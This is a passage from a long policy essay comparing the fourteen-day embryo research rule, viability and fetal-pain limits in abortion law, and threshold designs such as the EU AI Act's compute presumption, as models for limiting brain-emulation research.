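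Compliance since 2016 is better evidence. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that laboratories were now destroying embryos at fourteen days because the law required it, rather than because the technique failed. But British scientists who continued would risk prison, so their compliance shows that the law deters them, not that they accept the limit. The Rockefeller team's decision to stop is better evidence of acceptance because only professional guidelines restricted the team. Scientific American also reports that some scientists stopped growing embryo models at fourteen days, although the rule did not technically cover the models.

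It is still unclear how much these researchers gave up, because the only direct way to find out is to break the rule. Baylis says the two teams could have continued. Yet ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2021) stated, five years after they stopped, that nobody could yet keep a human embryo alive beyond fourteen days or the formation of the primitive streak. If the embryos would have died on day 15 anyway, the teams gave up little by stopping on day 13. Clark and colleagues, who helped write those guidelines, thought it should be possible to keep human embryos alive longer, since other scientists had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days.

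A shortage of embryos may also have held back research. The Nuffield Council reports that the number donated after IVF treatment in the UK fell from around 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, perhaps because researchers could use stem cells made from adult tissue for some of the same work. Patients were often willing to donate, but clinics without an arrangement with a research team seldom mentioned it, a problem that a longer limit would not solve.

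A limit on brain emulation could also go unbroken only because nobody was able to break it. Nobody could violate a ban on emulating a whole mouse brain until somebody had the map needed to build one. Compliance until then would be little evidence of whether a laboratory that had just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the map would stop. Adopting a limit early can still help. By 2016 embryologists had known about the fourteen-day limit for decades, which is probably why a team that was not legally bound by it stopped there.

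### How the ISSCR removed its ban

The ISSCR prohibited growing embryos beyond fourteen days in its 2016 guidelines, published in the same month as the two experiments. It said such experiments lacked a compelling scientific rationale, raised substantial ethical concerns or were illegal in many countries. On 26 May 2021 the society announced new guidelines without this prohibition.

The new guidelines did not set a later limit. They called on science academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions. If a country's public broadly supports the research, and local law and policy permit it, a specialised committee may consider a project that goes past day fourteen. The committee must decide whether the scientific aims justify the extra time, and make sure the researchers use as few embryos as possible. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the steering committee for the guidelines, said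 in a *Nature* article reprinted by *Scientific American* that he expected the review to get tougher the longer a researcher wanted to keep an embryo.

Under this system, each project has an endpoint, but there is no fixed day by which all projects must end. The guidelines also don't specify how to establish that the public broadly supports the research. A committee at an American university would have to decide that itself or wait for a national body to do so.

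Clark and colleagues describe how an ISSCR working group came to support lifting the prohibition over fourteen months. Most members wanted to extend the limit and some did not, but all eventually agreed to lift the prohibition. Their main reason was that scientists can see very little of what goes wrong between the second and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail and some defects of the heart and nervous system begin. Studying those defects would mean keeping embryos until about day 26 to 30. Researchers also need real embryos of that age to check whether embryo models develop correctly. If the models are accurate, they could replace embryos in some later studies.

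The members who preferred to wait pointed out that researchers had only just become able to study the second week of development, and that the methods for reaching day fourteen were still unreliable. They also thought scientists should explain to the public what the original compromise had achieved before asking for a new one.

One of the working group's arguments was that public discussion should start in 2021, because the ISSCR reviews its guidelines only every five years. That is a good reason to start a discussion, but the society could have done so while keeping the ban until the next revision.

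The working group also included people with a stake in the answer, such as Ali Brivanlou, a senior researcher on the Rockefeller experiment. People who do this research know most about what an extension would make possible, and the society had its ethics committee and outside experts review the proposals. But nobody consulted the public. Lovell-Badge acknowledged this and said that an international consultation would have been too big for the society to run.

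### The complaint about the order of events

Baylis called the decision a mistake. She did not object to discussing the fourteen-day limit, but she thought the discussion should come before any change and could just as legitimately consider a shorter limit. She argued that removing the ban first changed the rules on paper and possibly in practice. Countries with no law of their own could become havens for research past day fourteen, because the guidelines had been the only restriction there.

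Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021), in a letter to *Nature* headed *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research*, wrote that the new ISSCR guidelines did not rule out research on embryos outside the body at any stage of development. The three disagreed about the ethics of embryo research, but they all thought that at some stage an embryo becomes too developed to use, and that scientists should reassure the public that they accept this.

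The ISSCR can answer that its conditions already require public support, so no committee following the guidelines could approve such a project without it. This answers the charge that the society would let anyone do the research, but the guidelines still set no outer limit. If a country's public supported research to day 20, only the reviewing committee's judgement would, under the guidelines, stop a project from continuing to day 60.

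Baylis's own proposal is closer to the ISSCR's than a reader of her criticism might expect. She would set each project's limit by the shortest time it needs, so some projects would have to stop before day fourteen and others could continue past it. She objects mostly to who removed the old limit and when.

The change did not affect what British laboratories could do, as PET pointed out, because an Act of Parliament sets the limit there. In the United States, however, university committees and private funders often rely on the ISSCR's guidelines, so it removed one of the few restraints they had. Scientists can quickly adopt a limit on their own work, which is one of the attractions of such a limit for brain emulation, but they can remove it just as quickly.

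Some researchers welcomed the lack of a new day limit. Aryeh Warmflash, a stem-cell biologist at Rice University, thought it wise not to propose "another 'X-day' rule". But he also wanted more guidance on how to weigh an experiment's benefits against the ethical concerns, which is usually hard to know when a standard replaces a rule.

### Why the new proposals say 28 days

Other bodies have preferred to keep a fixed limit but extend it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA did so in 2024. In 2025 Alejandro De Los Angeles and colleagues published a road map in *Nature* for extending the limit to 28 days. The Nuffield Council cites them among researchers who think the present rule obstructs work that could transform the field.

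The case for 28 days depends partly on what scientists can already study. They can study embryos in the laboratory before day fourteen, and from around day 28 they can obtain embryonic tissue donated after a miscarriage or an abortion. The two weeks between are often called the "black box" of human development, and a 28-day limit would allow laboratory research on embryos during that period.

A 28-day limit would also suit research on the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The tube starts as a flat sheet of cells that folds over and closes along its length, usually by about day 28. If the lower end fails to close, the baby has spina bifida. A laboratory that has to stop at day fourteen cannot observe any of this, and one that had to stop at day 21 would miss most of the closing.

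Supporters of a 28-day limit add that an embryo of that age cannot feel anything. Few dispute this, since the earliest estimate of when any kind of pain could begin is about twelve weeks. The limit would leave a safety margin of about eight weeks, compared with ten under the present rule.

It is less certain that the research would deliver what its supporters hope. In 2017 the Nuffield Council held a workshop on this and found no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer. The scientific case may have improved since. But an embryo in a dish grows without a womb, and the longer it grows there, the less confident researchers can be that it is developing as it would in a pregnancy.

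### Whether 28 is better grounded than fourteen

The 14-day and 28-day limits rest on different kinds of reason. The Warnock committee based its limit on what was about to change in the embryo, while advocates of 28 days mainly consider how long scientists need embryos before they can use something else.

| | Fourteen days | Twenty-eight days |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest landmark | The primitive streak is about to appear | The neural tube has usually just closed |
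| Nervous system | Not yet begun | Begun several days earlier |
| Time before the earliest estimate of pain | About ten weeks | About eight weeks |
| Main reason to stop there | No definite individual exists yet | Donated tissue becomes available |
| Within reach when proposed? | No | Nobody has shown that it is |

The argument from donated tissue has one strength, which is that it gives a reason to stop. A scientist who can learn what she needs from existing tissue has no need to grow an embryo. However, the Nuffield Council notes that access to this tissue is limited. The tissue also comes from embryos that have died, so it can show what an embryo looked like on a certain day but not how it developed. A researcher who wanted to watch a heart develop in week five could therefore make almost the same argument that had taken the limit to 28 days.

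Neural tube closure explains why somebody studying spina bifida needs about 28 days, but not why an embryo should matter more afterwards. As a moral landmark, it would even count against the proposal, because by then the embryo has formed the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord, which the fourteen-day limit was early enough to avoid. Warnock took comfort from the absence of any nervous system. Anyone who shared her view would have to accept a weaker assurance at 28 days, that the nervous system has started to form but cannot yet produce feeling.

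Some evidence supports a shorter extension on Warnock's terms. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes research by British scientists on rare embryonic material 16 to 19 days old, in which the cells had not yet begun to turn into nerve tissue. That would support a limit a few days later than the present one, perhaps close to the seventeen days that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists once suggested, but not a limit of 28 days.

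The absence of sentience would permit a limit of 28 days, but also one of 35 or 42. Someone concerned only with suffering would therefore have no reason to stop at either limit Parliament might choose, and would regard both as very cautious.

A 28-day limit would also be harder to check against the embryo itself. The primitive streak is a fairly clear sign that an embryo has reached the fourteen-day limit. Days would be just as easy to count at 28, but an embryo's age would be a rougher guide to its stage, since Clark and colleagues put the stage researchers want to reach at anywhere from day 26 to day 30.

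On the other hand, a 28-day limit is as easy to remember as a fourteen-day one, because it is exactly four weeks, and people could support it for different reasons. According to the Nuffield Council, Jewish tradition treats day 40 as an important point, and many Islamic scholars place the arrival of the soul at 40 days or later. A 28-day limit falls before both. The Council warns against taking this as an endorsement of the limit by either tradition, since both also value early embryos for other reasons.

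This suggests that 28 days is a reasonable limit for anyone who already accepts that benefits to research can justify a longer one. But the embryo's development gives no stronger basis for 28 days than it did for fourteen. The circumstances would also be the same as in 1990, because no laboratory has shown that it can keep a human embryo alive for 28 days. Researchers would give up nothing at first by obeying the new limit, so their early compliance would again be little evidence that it can restrain research.

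### The slippery slope

Many people who oppose an extension worry less about day 28 than about what would follow. Their worry has a logical and a social form.

In its logical form, the argument is that no single day makes a moral difference, so if research is acceptable on day fourteen, it must be acceptable on day fifteen, and so on up to birth. But the same reasoning also leads backwards from a ban on day fifteen to a ban on day one, so it undermines the fourteen-day limit as much as it defends it. A gradual process can justify setting a limit somewhere without justifying one exact place, as with the voting age.

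A better version of the argument concerns the reasons for moving the limit. Sophia McCully had argued for 28 days largely from the expected benefits, and Blackshaw and Rodger replied that she had not dealt with the Warnock committee's reasons for having a limit. If benefits are enough to override those reasons at fourteen days, supporters of a 28-day limit need to explain what would stop new benefits from overriding the next one. They could say that an embryo's moral value grows as it develops, so each extension needs stronger reasons than the last. That answer is coherent, but nobody has a scale for comparing an embryo's moral value with the strength of the reasons for an extension.

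The social form is a prediction about people. It could come true even if every step were illogical. The American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways in which this happens in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). Applied to embryos, they would work roughly like this:

- Laboratories that had bought equipment and learned methods for reaching day 28 could get to day 35 more cheaply, so the next extension would offer more for less.
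- Some people take the law as a guide to what is right, and would come to find research at 28 days acceptable because it was legal.
- Few people would bother to fight over an extra two or three days, although many such changes could add up to a large one.
- Scientists and companies that depended on older embryos would become a lobby for keeping them longer.
- A victory for one extension would make its supporters look strong, and legislators might be less willing to oppose them next time.

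Warnock's fear that a request for two more days would lead to another was of the third kind. It doesn't fit the present proposals well, because doubling the limit is a conspicuous change that Parliament would have to debate and vote on in the UK. A more serious risk seems to be that going further would become easier, since each new technique in this field has been followed by pressure on the rule. Better cultures to day 28 might reduce that pressure if they helped scientists build reliable embryo models, but the Nuffield Council expects that researchers will always need some real embryos to check the models against.

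Legislators who reopen a limit on a sensitive matter sometimes make it stricter. The 1990 Act that created the fourteen-day rule also reduced the general time limit for abortion in Great Britain from an effective 28 weeks to 24. The closest thing to an example of the opposite is the ISSCR, which went from a firm limit to none in a single revision, but it is a scientific society and did not have to win over voters who disliked the change.

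The bioethicist Giulia Cavaliere, whose work the Nuffield Council draws on, argues that extending the limit could do harm even if it never moved again. People who already fear a slippery slope might see an extension of even a few days as proof that they were right, and trust researchers less. A government could reduce the damage by explaining its reasons and consulting people first, which is another argument for the order that Baylis wanted.

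Sarah Chan, also a bioethicist, takes a different view in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018). She treats the rule as a fence, where society pauses, looks at what has changed and decides whether to continue. On this view, willingness to reconsider the limit is part of responsible government and not a sign of a slippery slope, because society would be choosing to go further rather than losing control.

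Chan's reply works against the claim that any revision is a step down a slippery slope, but it leaves open whether the people reviewing a limit could decide to keep it. If every pause for review ended in an extension, a critic could fairly say that the limit only slowed people down. The pause has to come before anyone relaxes the limit, and those deciding must be truly able to keep or lower it. The ISSCR's revision failed the first condition. For brain emulation, it would help to settle in advance who must agree before a limit moves, because by the time a laboratory reaches it, the people most eager to decide will be those who want to go on.

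### What members of the public have said

In 2017 the BBC commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,740 people in the UK about extending the limit to 28 days. 48% supported the extension, 19% preferred to keep the existing limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research altogether, and 23% did not know. Among those who gave an opinion, 62% supported an extension. It is debatable whether that amounts to the "broad public support" that the ISSCR requires, particularly when almost a quarter of the sample had no view.

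Polls like this record first reactions. A public dialogue involves far fewer people, but they have time to hear from experts and talk to one another. HDBI, a Wellcome-funded research initiative on human development, commissioned one in the UK in 2023. According to the Nuffield Council, participants were generally open to reviewing the limit or extending it modestly, especially if this would help to explain miscarriage or improve IVF. They also worried about slippery slopes and misuse, and wanted clear boundaries to remain.

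The headline of PET's news report, *Public open to doubling of 14 day limit on embryo research*, was more specific, and doubling a limit is more than "modestly" usually implies. HDBI's scientists also stood to benefit from a longer limit. Neither point shows that the participants' views were insincere, but a group of this size provides much better evidence of what people care about after discussion than of how many people share those concerns.

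The Nuffield Council has since run a larger exercise with the government-backed programme Sciencewise. *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, the Council's guide to the project, describes plans for conversations with about 200 people from communities that health research often neglects. A separate Citizens' Summit would bring together 100 to 110 people chosen to reflect the UK population. The organisers decided against a vote because they wanted to learn what people valued and why, and because a vote by a hundred people might have looked like a verdict.

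The conversations began in November 2025, and *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced the start of the summit in February. By late April both were complete or nearly so. The minutes of *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) record that the two groups had expressed very similar values, but not which limit they favoured. The independent oversight group asked for the final report to include the views of people who wanted a lower limit or no limit, and to explain what had changed anyone's mind.

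### The law in December 2026

The UK limit is still fourteen days. The HFEA wants Parliament to extend it, and the Nuffield Council has been preparing a report to inform that decision. The Council plans to set out the options and what each would involve, without campaigning for a particular outcome.

The Council first promised that report for the summer of 2026, and then for the autumn, together with the findings of the public dialogue. The Council does not appear to have released it by 5 December. On 3 December the Council updated *Public dialogue*, a web page where visitors can listen to fictional conversations about the rule's future, and the page still presented the question as open.

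No country appears to have put 28 days into law. The Dutch limit remains fourteen days, three years after the Health Council recommended doubling it. France is due to revise its bioethics law, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what the revision might mean for embryos and embryo models. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* explains that Japan's fourteen-day rule appears in several sets of government guidelines, most of which are not linked to any law. Officials could presumably revise those guidelines without asking the legislature, so Japan may find it easier to change its limit.

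## How limits based on a principle move with the evidence

A limit based on a principle seems more durable than one based on a number. If a law forbids research on anything that can feel pain, a scientist who wants to go further has to argue that the subject can't feel pain, not just that two more days would be useful. Few such limits have existed long enough to test whether they last longer, but two cases have a useful history. American abortion law relied for almost half a century on viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, and British doctors have reviewed the evidence on fetal pain three times since 1997.

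### Viability in American law

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court limited how states could regulate abortion at each stage of pregnancy. During the first trimester, a state had to leave the decision to the woman and her doctor. After that, it could regulate abortion to protect her health. Once the fetus was viable, it could ban abortion except where the woman's life or health was at risk. The Court noted that doctors usually put viability at about 28 weeks, though it might come as early as 24. Later rulings kept the definition of viability flexible so that it could follow advances in medicine.

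Those advances soon came. In her dissent in *Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health* (1983), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cited a study in which babies born before 25 weeks, and weighing at least 500 grams, had a 20% chance of survival. She also mentioned a baby born at 22 weeks who was thriving in Los Angeles. The other boundary was moving later. Abortions after the first trimester had become so much safer that the majority struck down the city's rule that all of them take place in a hospital. O'Connor wrote that the framework was "clearly on a collision course with itself", because states could ban abortion earlier in pregnancy than before but had to wait longer to regulate it for the sake of the woman's health.

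She also complained that judges now had to "pretend to act as science review boards". The majority relied on standards that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) had changed in 1982, after the trial. Until then, ACOG had recommended a hospital for every second-trimester abortion, much as the city required. A law that followed expert advice could thus become unconstitutional because the experts had changed their advice.

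O'Connor thought viability might reach the first trimester before long, but it has not. The youngest babies known to have survived were born at about 21 weeks, only a week or so earlier than the one in Los Angeles. The lungs of a younger fetus cannot yet take in enough oxygen. But many more babies born at 22 to 24 weeks now survive. How far viability has moved therefore depends on whether the word means that a baby could conceivably survive or that it has a reasonable chance.

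Nine years later, in *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992), O'Connor and two other US Supreme Court justices wrote the opinion that kept the viability line. They dropped the division into trimesters, so viability was the only moving boundary left and had no other to collide with. They also wrote that the rule was equally sound whether viability came at 28 weeks, as it usually had in 1973, or at 23 or 24.

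The viability line lasted until the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), a case about a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after fifteen weeks. The majority's main ground was that the US Constitution contains no right to abortion, an argument that would have ended the line even if viability had stayed at 28 weeks since 1973. The majority also objected that viability depends on the state of medicine. Under the old rule, a state could now protect a fetus of 26 weeks but could not have protected an identical one in 1973. In their dissent, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan described the viability rule as a balance between the woman's interests and the state's, but the majority no longer accepted that the Constitution required such a balance.

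### Twenty-four weeks in Britain

British law also began with viability. A 1929 Act made it a crime to destroy a child capable of being born alive, and presumed that any fetus of 28 weeks was capable of this. When Parliament lowered the general limit for abortion to 24 weeks in 1990, it took account of the improved survival of premature babies, but it didn't write that reason into the law. For most abortions, the legal limit therefore depends on how long the pregnancy has lasted, whatever the fetus's chances of survival.

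In 2008, some MPs argued that neonatal care had improved enough to justify a lower abortion limit. A Commons committee had reported the year before that survival had improved for babies born at 24 weeks or later, but not for those born earlier. The House voted on limits of 12, 16, 20 and 22 weeks and rejected them all. The vote on 22 weeks was the closest, at 304 to 233.

The American limit also moved from about 28 weeks to about 24, so both countries ended up with much the same limit. The American limit moved gradually as hospitals improved, and doctors and judges had to work out where it was, while the British limit moved once, on a date that everyone knew in advance. The disadvantage of the British method is that the number can become outdated. More babies born at 22 and 23 weeks survive now than in 2008, so anyone who thinks the limit should follow viability has a stronger case for lowering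 it than those MPs had. But people who support 24 weeks for another reason, such as giving women time to decide if they discover a pregnancy late, don't need to change their minds.

### Three reviews of fetal pain

The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the British body that once suggested a seventeen-day limit for embryo research, has never had the power to set a legal limit based on pain, but its reviews show what would have happened to such a limit.

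The first review put the earliest awareness some time after 26 weeks. *Fetuses cannot feel pain before 26 weeks* (Wise, 1997) reported that the college nevertheless advised doctors to consider pain relief from 24 weeks, a two-week safety margin, because it is hard to be sure how old a fetus is. A Commons committee and a minister prompted the second review, according to spiked's *Abortion is more than a scientific issue* (2010). It concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain "in any sense" before 24 weeks, because the nerves that carry signals to the cortex are not yet connected. It judged pain very unlikely even after 24 weeks, on the grounds that the fetus stays asleep and sedated in the womb.

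In 1999, the psychologist Stuart Derbyshire, one of the best-known sceptics of fetal pain, argued that anything worth calling pain needs about twelve months of development after birth. In 2020, he and John Bockmann, who hold opposing views on abortion, argued that neuroscience could not rule out pain from as early as twelve weeks of pregnancy, about a year and a half earlier than Derbyshire's previous estimate.

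In *What We Can Say About “Fetal Pain”*, Derbyshire (2022) explained why he had come to doubt that pain needs the cortex. One patient still felt pain despite extensive damage to the areas that scientists thought produced it. Two people who had never been able to feel pain showed activity in those areas when researchers applied a stimulus that would hurt anyone else. The 2020 article added that nerve fibres reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, from about twelve weeks. In ferrets, sounds produce activity in this layer in a layout much like that in the mature cortex.

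This is weak evidence for pain at twelve weeks. It includes very few patients, and the ferret evidence is about hearing rather than pain in human fetuses. Dominsky and Solt (2026) point out in *Fetal Pain* that even if pain doesn't need a mature cortex, these early circuits may not be enough for it. Derbyshire also changed his view partly because he changed his idea of what pain is. He had once required a being to know it is in pain, but he now allowed for a raw feeling without reflection. A limit that referred to "pain" could therefore move by months without any new evidence about fetuses.

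By contrast, the RCOG's third review, in 2022, judged pain unlikely before 28 weeks. Fitzgerald (2024), in *RCOG update on fetal awareness*, presented some of the evidence, much of which comes from premature babies. In one study, babies born before 28 weeks reacted more to a nappy change than to a heel prick. Babies' facial expressions begin to differ between harmful and harmless stimuli only at about 33 weeks. Fitzgerald interprets the earlier reactions as a general response to being touched. That is a fair reading, though a baby who reacts similarly to harmful and harmless touch might find both unpleasant.

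Others put more weight on stress responses. In experiments on fetuses from about 18 weeks, doctors passed a needle either into a vein inside the abdomen, where there are nerves, or into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, where there are none. Stress hormones rose only when the needle entered the abdomen, and a dose of the painkiller fentanyl reduced the response. Mohamed, Reissland and Anand, in *An evidence-based discussion of fetal pain and stress*, count results like these as sufficient proof of pain in the second half of pregnancy. Dominsky and Solt think the results show only that the fetus detects harm and reacts to it, and conclude that nobody has established when pain begins.

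### How far the limit would have moved

Suppose that in 1997 Parliament had banned a procedure from two weeks before the age at which pain begins, and had tied that age either to the RCOG's latest review or to the earliest estimate that researchers seriously defended. The second column treats Derbyshire and Bockmann's figure as the earliest such estimate from 2020 onward.

| Year | Limit tied to the RCOG | Limit tied to the earliest estimate |
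|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 24 weeks | Not calculated |
| 2010 | 22 weeks | Not calculated |
| 2020 | 22 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2022 | 26 weeks | 10 weeks |

By 2022, two laws with the same principle and safety margin would have set limits sixteen weeks apart if one had followed Derbyshire and Bockmann and the other the RCOG. The scientists disagreed less than this gap suggests. Derbyshire and Bockmann asked when pain is possible, while the RCOG asked when it is likely, and pain at 20 weeks could be possible but unlikely. A legislature that wants its limit to follow the evidence must first say how probable pain has to be for the limit to apply.

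A limit that moves with the evidence must also say whose reading of the evidence counts. When asked in January 2019 when an unborn child can feel pain, the British health department answered that it had made no assessment and referred to the RCOG's 2010 review, according to UK Parliament's *Foetuses* (2018). If the law had automatically followed the RCOG's reviews, a panel of specialists convened by the college would have moved the limit twice, in opposite directions, without a vote. A law tied to ACOG's advice would have had a different limit, since ACOG says that a fetus cannot feel pain until at least 24 to 25 weeks.

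People who cared about the result would have had strong reason to pressure the college, and some did even though its reviews had no direct legal effect. Much of the press portrayed the 2010 review as political. The Pro-Life APPG (2020), a group of British parliamentarians who oppose abortion, cited Derbyshire and Bockmann when it called for a reappraisal. In UK Parliament's *Foetuses* (2022), a questioner asked the government to make the college publish its peer reviewers' comments.

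Derbyshire called the kind of pain he now considered possible "insufficient to demand changes in the law or clinical practice". Derbyshire (2026), in *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, adds that science alone cannot tell people how to act when evidence is sparse or impossible to get.

### Three ways a principled line can fail

Limits based on viability and fetal pain move for different reasons. Viability itself moves as technology improves, because better incubators let younger fetuses survive. Research on fetal pain changes only the estimate of when it begins. Whether a 20-week fetus felt pain in 1997 did not depend on what the RCOG thought. A limit can also fail because people abandon the principle behind it, as the US Supreme Court did with viability in 2022.

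Technology is a limited threat to a sentience threshold for emulations, because no invention elsewhere can make an emulation that is already running start to feel. But a regulator would probably have to base the threshold on a proxy, such as the size of the smallest model that could plausibly suffer. If engineers later reproduced the same abilities in a model a tenth of the size, that figure would become outdated, much as 28 weeks did.

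Revised estimates are the most serious threat to these limits. Estimates of when a fetus can first feel pain have moved by months, even though researchers can study premature babies and ask adults with brain damage what they feel. Researchers have no comparable group of emulations to study, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether software can feel at all, so estimates for emulations could change much more on much less evidence. Mapping a mouse brain would take years, so a laboratory could begin when experts thought the emulation would feel nothing and finish after they had changed their minds. If they changed their minds only after the laboratory had run the emulation, any suffering would already have happened.

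Governments might also abandon the principle by deciding that the suffering of software doesn't matter. A government that became convinced that computers cannot feel would only be revising its estimate, and the reason for the threshold would remain. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, since a government that wanted the benefits of the research could present either decision as a scientific one. A sentience threshold would be more vulnerable to being abandoned in this way than the British 24-week limit, because it has only one reason behind it.

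### Whether a moving line is a failure

Defenders of principled lines can reply that a line works as intended when it moves for good reasons, and the history of surgery on newborns supports them. Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns without adequate anaesthesia, partly because they feared the drugs would do harm and partly because many assumed that newborns could not feel pain. Practice changed after trials showed that anaesthesia was safe and improved recovery, whereas a fixed rule based on the beliefs of 1980 would have prolonged the mistake.

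The strength of this reply depends on the principle. If viability matters because other people can then care for the child without the woman, it is reasonable for the line to move when hospitals improve. But it is strange to give identical fetuses different protection depending on the year and the nearest hospital if viability matters because of what the fetus itself is like. A limit based on pain avoids this problem because new evidence about pain always bears on the reason for the limit.

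But accepting the reply means giving up much of the original hope that a reason would keep the limit fixed. The RCOG's first two estimates lasted thirteen and twelve years, while the fourteen-day and 24-week limits have not changed since 1990. Viability lasted 49 years in American law, so limits based on a principle are not always short-lived, but the number of weeks it corresponded to changed during that time.

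A principle does restrict which arguments can move the line. The main argument for extending the fourteen-day limit to 28 days is the expected benefits of research. Those benefits would not justify moving a limit based on suffering unless its supporters were willing to accept some suffering in exchange for them. Otherwise, the case for moving it would have to rest on evidence about suffering, which for emulations is weak enough that a laboratory could interpret it in its own favour.

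## Gates that join a countable trigger to a review of the evidence

A laboratory would have less room to read weak evidence in its own favour if it had to stop at a set number and someone else judged the evidence. Several laws and proposals combine a count with a principle in this way. Depending on the rule, a project that reaches the number may have to end, go to reviewers or show that it is harmless. The limit may also expire on a set date.

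### A count with a safety margin

The simplest combination uses the principle only once, to set a number. Experts estimate where suffering could begin, and a legislature subtracts a safety margin and writes the resulting number into law, so that laboratories only have to count from then on.

The margin has to be large enough for the mistakes people are likely to make. The RCOG's two-week margin for fetal pain relief allowed for errors in dating a pregnancy, but not for a change of mind as large as Derbyshire's. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) deals with such revisions by starting from the earliest credible estimate. He would consider precautions for human fetuses from the start of the second trimester, and would move that line if the estimate moved. He notes that by that standard alone, Parliament could relax the fourteen-day rule a good deal.

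Subtracting a margin works for embryos because an earlier limit is always safer. A lower neuron count is not always safer for emulations, since a small model might include circuits for pain that a larger one lacks. A regulator could instead build the margin into the timing, by requiring the review before a model first runs. Nobody would then need to know how many neurons are enough for suffering.

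### A count that opens a review

A numerical threshold can trigger an independent review instead of a ban, as day fourteen now does in the ISSCR's guidelines. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary review rather than the end of the project, so the regulator can set the threshold low.

The trigger may also be a count of evidence. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of thumb under which animals that meet at least five of the eight criteria for sentience should count as sentient in welfare law. Experts have to decide whether the animals meet each criterion before anyone can apply the count. As with organoids, the count would be of little use for a new emulation, which has no behaviour to assess until it runs.

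A review trigger fails if the reviewers approve every project. They may do this in good faith if each project seems only slightly riskier than the last and nobody has told them what would justify a refusal.

### A presumption that the laboratory can rebut

Under a rebuttable presumption, the law assumes that anything past the number is risky until its maker shows otherwise. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to reduce possible dangers. The danger comes from what a model can do, which is hard to measure, so the Act uses the number of arithmetic operations in the model's training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A machine performing a billion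 billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many.

A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the figure, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. So, unlike under a plain bright line, developers can't be sure of avoiding the extra duties by stopping just short of 10²⁵.

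The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and must do so when advances in technology require it, for example when better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the duties would apply from 2 August 2025 and that companies had a further year to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July, but the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10²⁵ in September.

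The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. This suits a law about products but would not suit brain emulation, because an emulation could suffer in a laboratory even if no one ever sold it.

A regulator might presume that any model with more than a million neurons copied from a mammal could suffer, unless the laboratory shows otherwise. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet Birch reports that there is no evidence that it generates experience, and that people born without one can have otherwise normal cognitive development. A laboratory emulating only a cerebellum could therefore reasonably ask for an exemption.

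Most laboratories would find the presumption harder to rebut than an AI developer would, because a developer can test what its model does, but no test shows that an emulation feels nothing. Demanding proof would therefore turn the presumption into a ban. But if the regulator accepts any respectable theory, a laboratory can cite integrated information theory and win an exemption for every emulation on an ordinary computer. The regulator would have to say in advance which arguments it will accept. The safest is probably that the emulation lacks every brain structure that a credible theory connects with feeling.

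### Limits with an end date

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines could add to it enormously and irreversibly, since they might one day far outnumber people. Nobody can calculate the size of the risk without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering.

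Metzinger pairs the ban with a programme of research into suffering, whose results could end the ban early, narrow it or extend it beyond 2050. He does not predict that the danger will be over by then. As a start, he names four conditions that he thinks any being must meet to suffer. One is consciousness, and another is a conscious model of itself, without which it could not experience pain as its own. If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four, and the ban could shrink to cover only systems that might meet them all. He also warns that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may be what first creates it.

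Birch questions the word "knowingly" because people can be reckless without knowing it, like a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely. He suspects that most AI researchers don't believe they are risking the creation of a sentient being, and he doubts that anyone can say which kinds of AI research run that risk. Identifying the risky research is less of a problem for brain emulation, because Birch counts neuron-by-neuron copying of animals that may be sentient among the clearer routes to artificial sentience. He also worries that a ban may go further than necessary, since it would give up knowledge about living brains and perhaps the chance to replace some animal experiments. Even so, he wants the proposal included among the options for public debate.

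If a ban expires unless somebody renews it, the laboratory benefits from every delay in the review. If a permission expires instead, delay stops the work, which gives the laboratory a reason to produce its evidence on time. Birch's comparison with factory farming favours an expiring permission. He asks readers to imagine going back to the 1950s and stopping the breeding of very fast-growing chickens before the industry depended on them, because suffering on that scale can be easy to prevent beforehand and very difficult to prevent afterwards.

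A law can also tie its review to a technical step, since nobody knows in advance how fast a science will progress. It could require a review once anyone has mapped a tenth of a mouse brain, which is more than current projects aim for but far short of a complete map. The law would have to define the step precisely, because the people who reach it may prefer to deny it.

### How Birch's framework works

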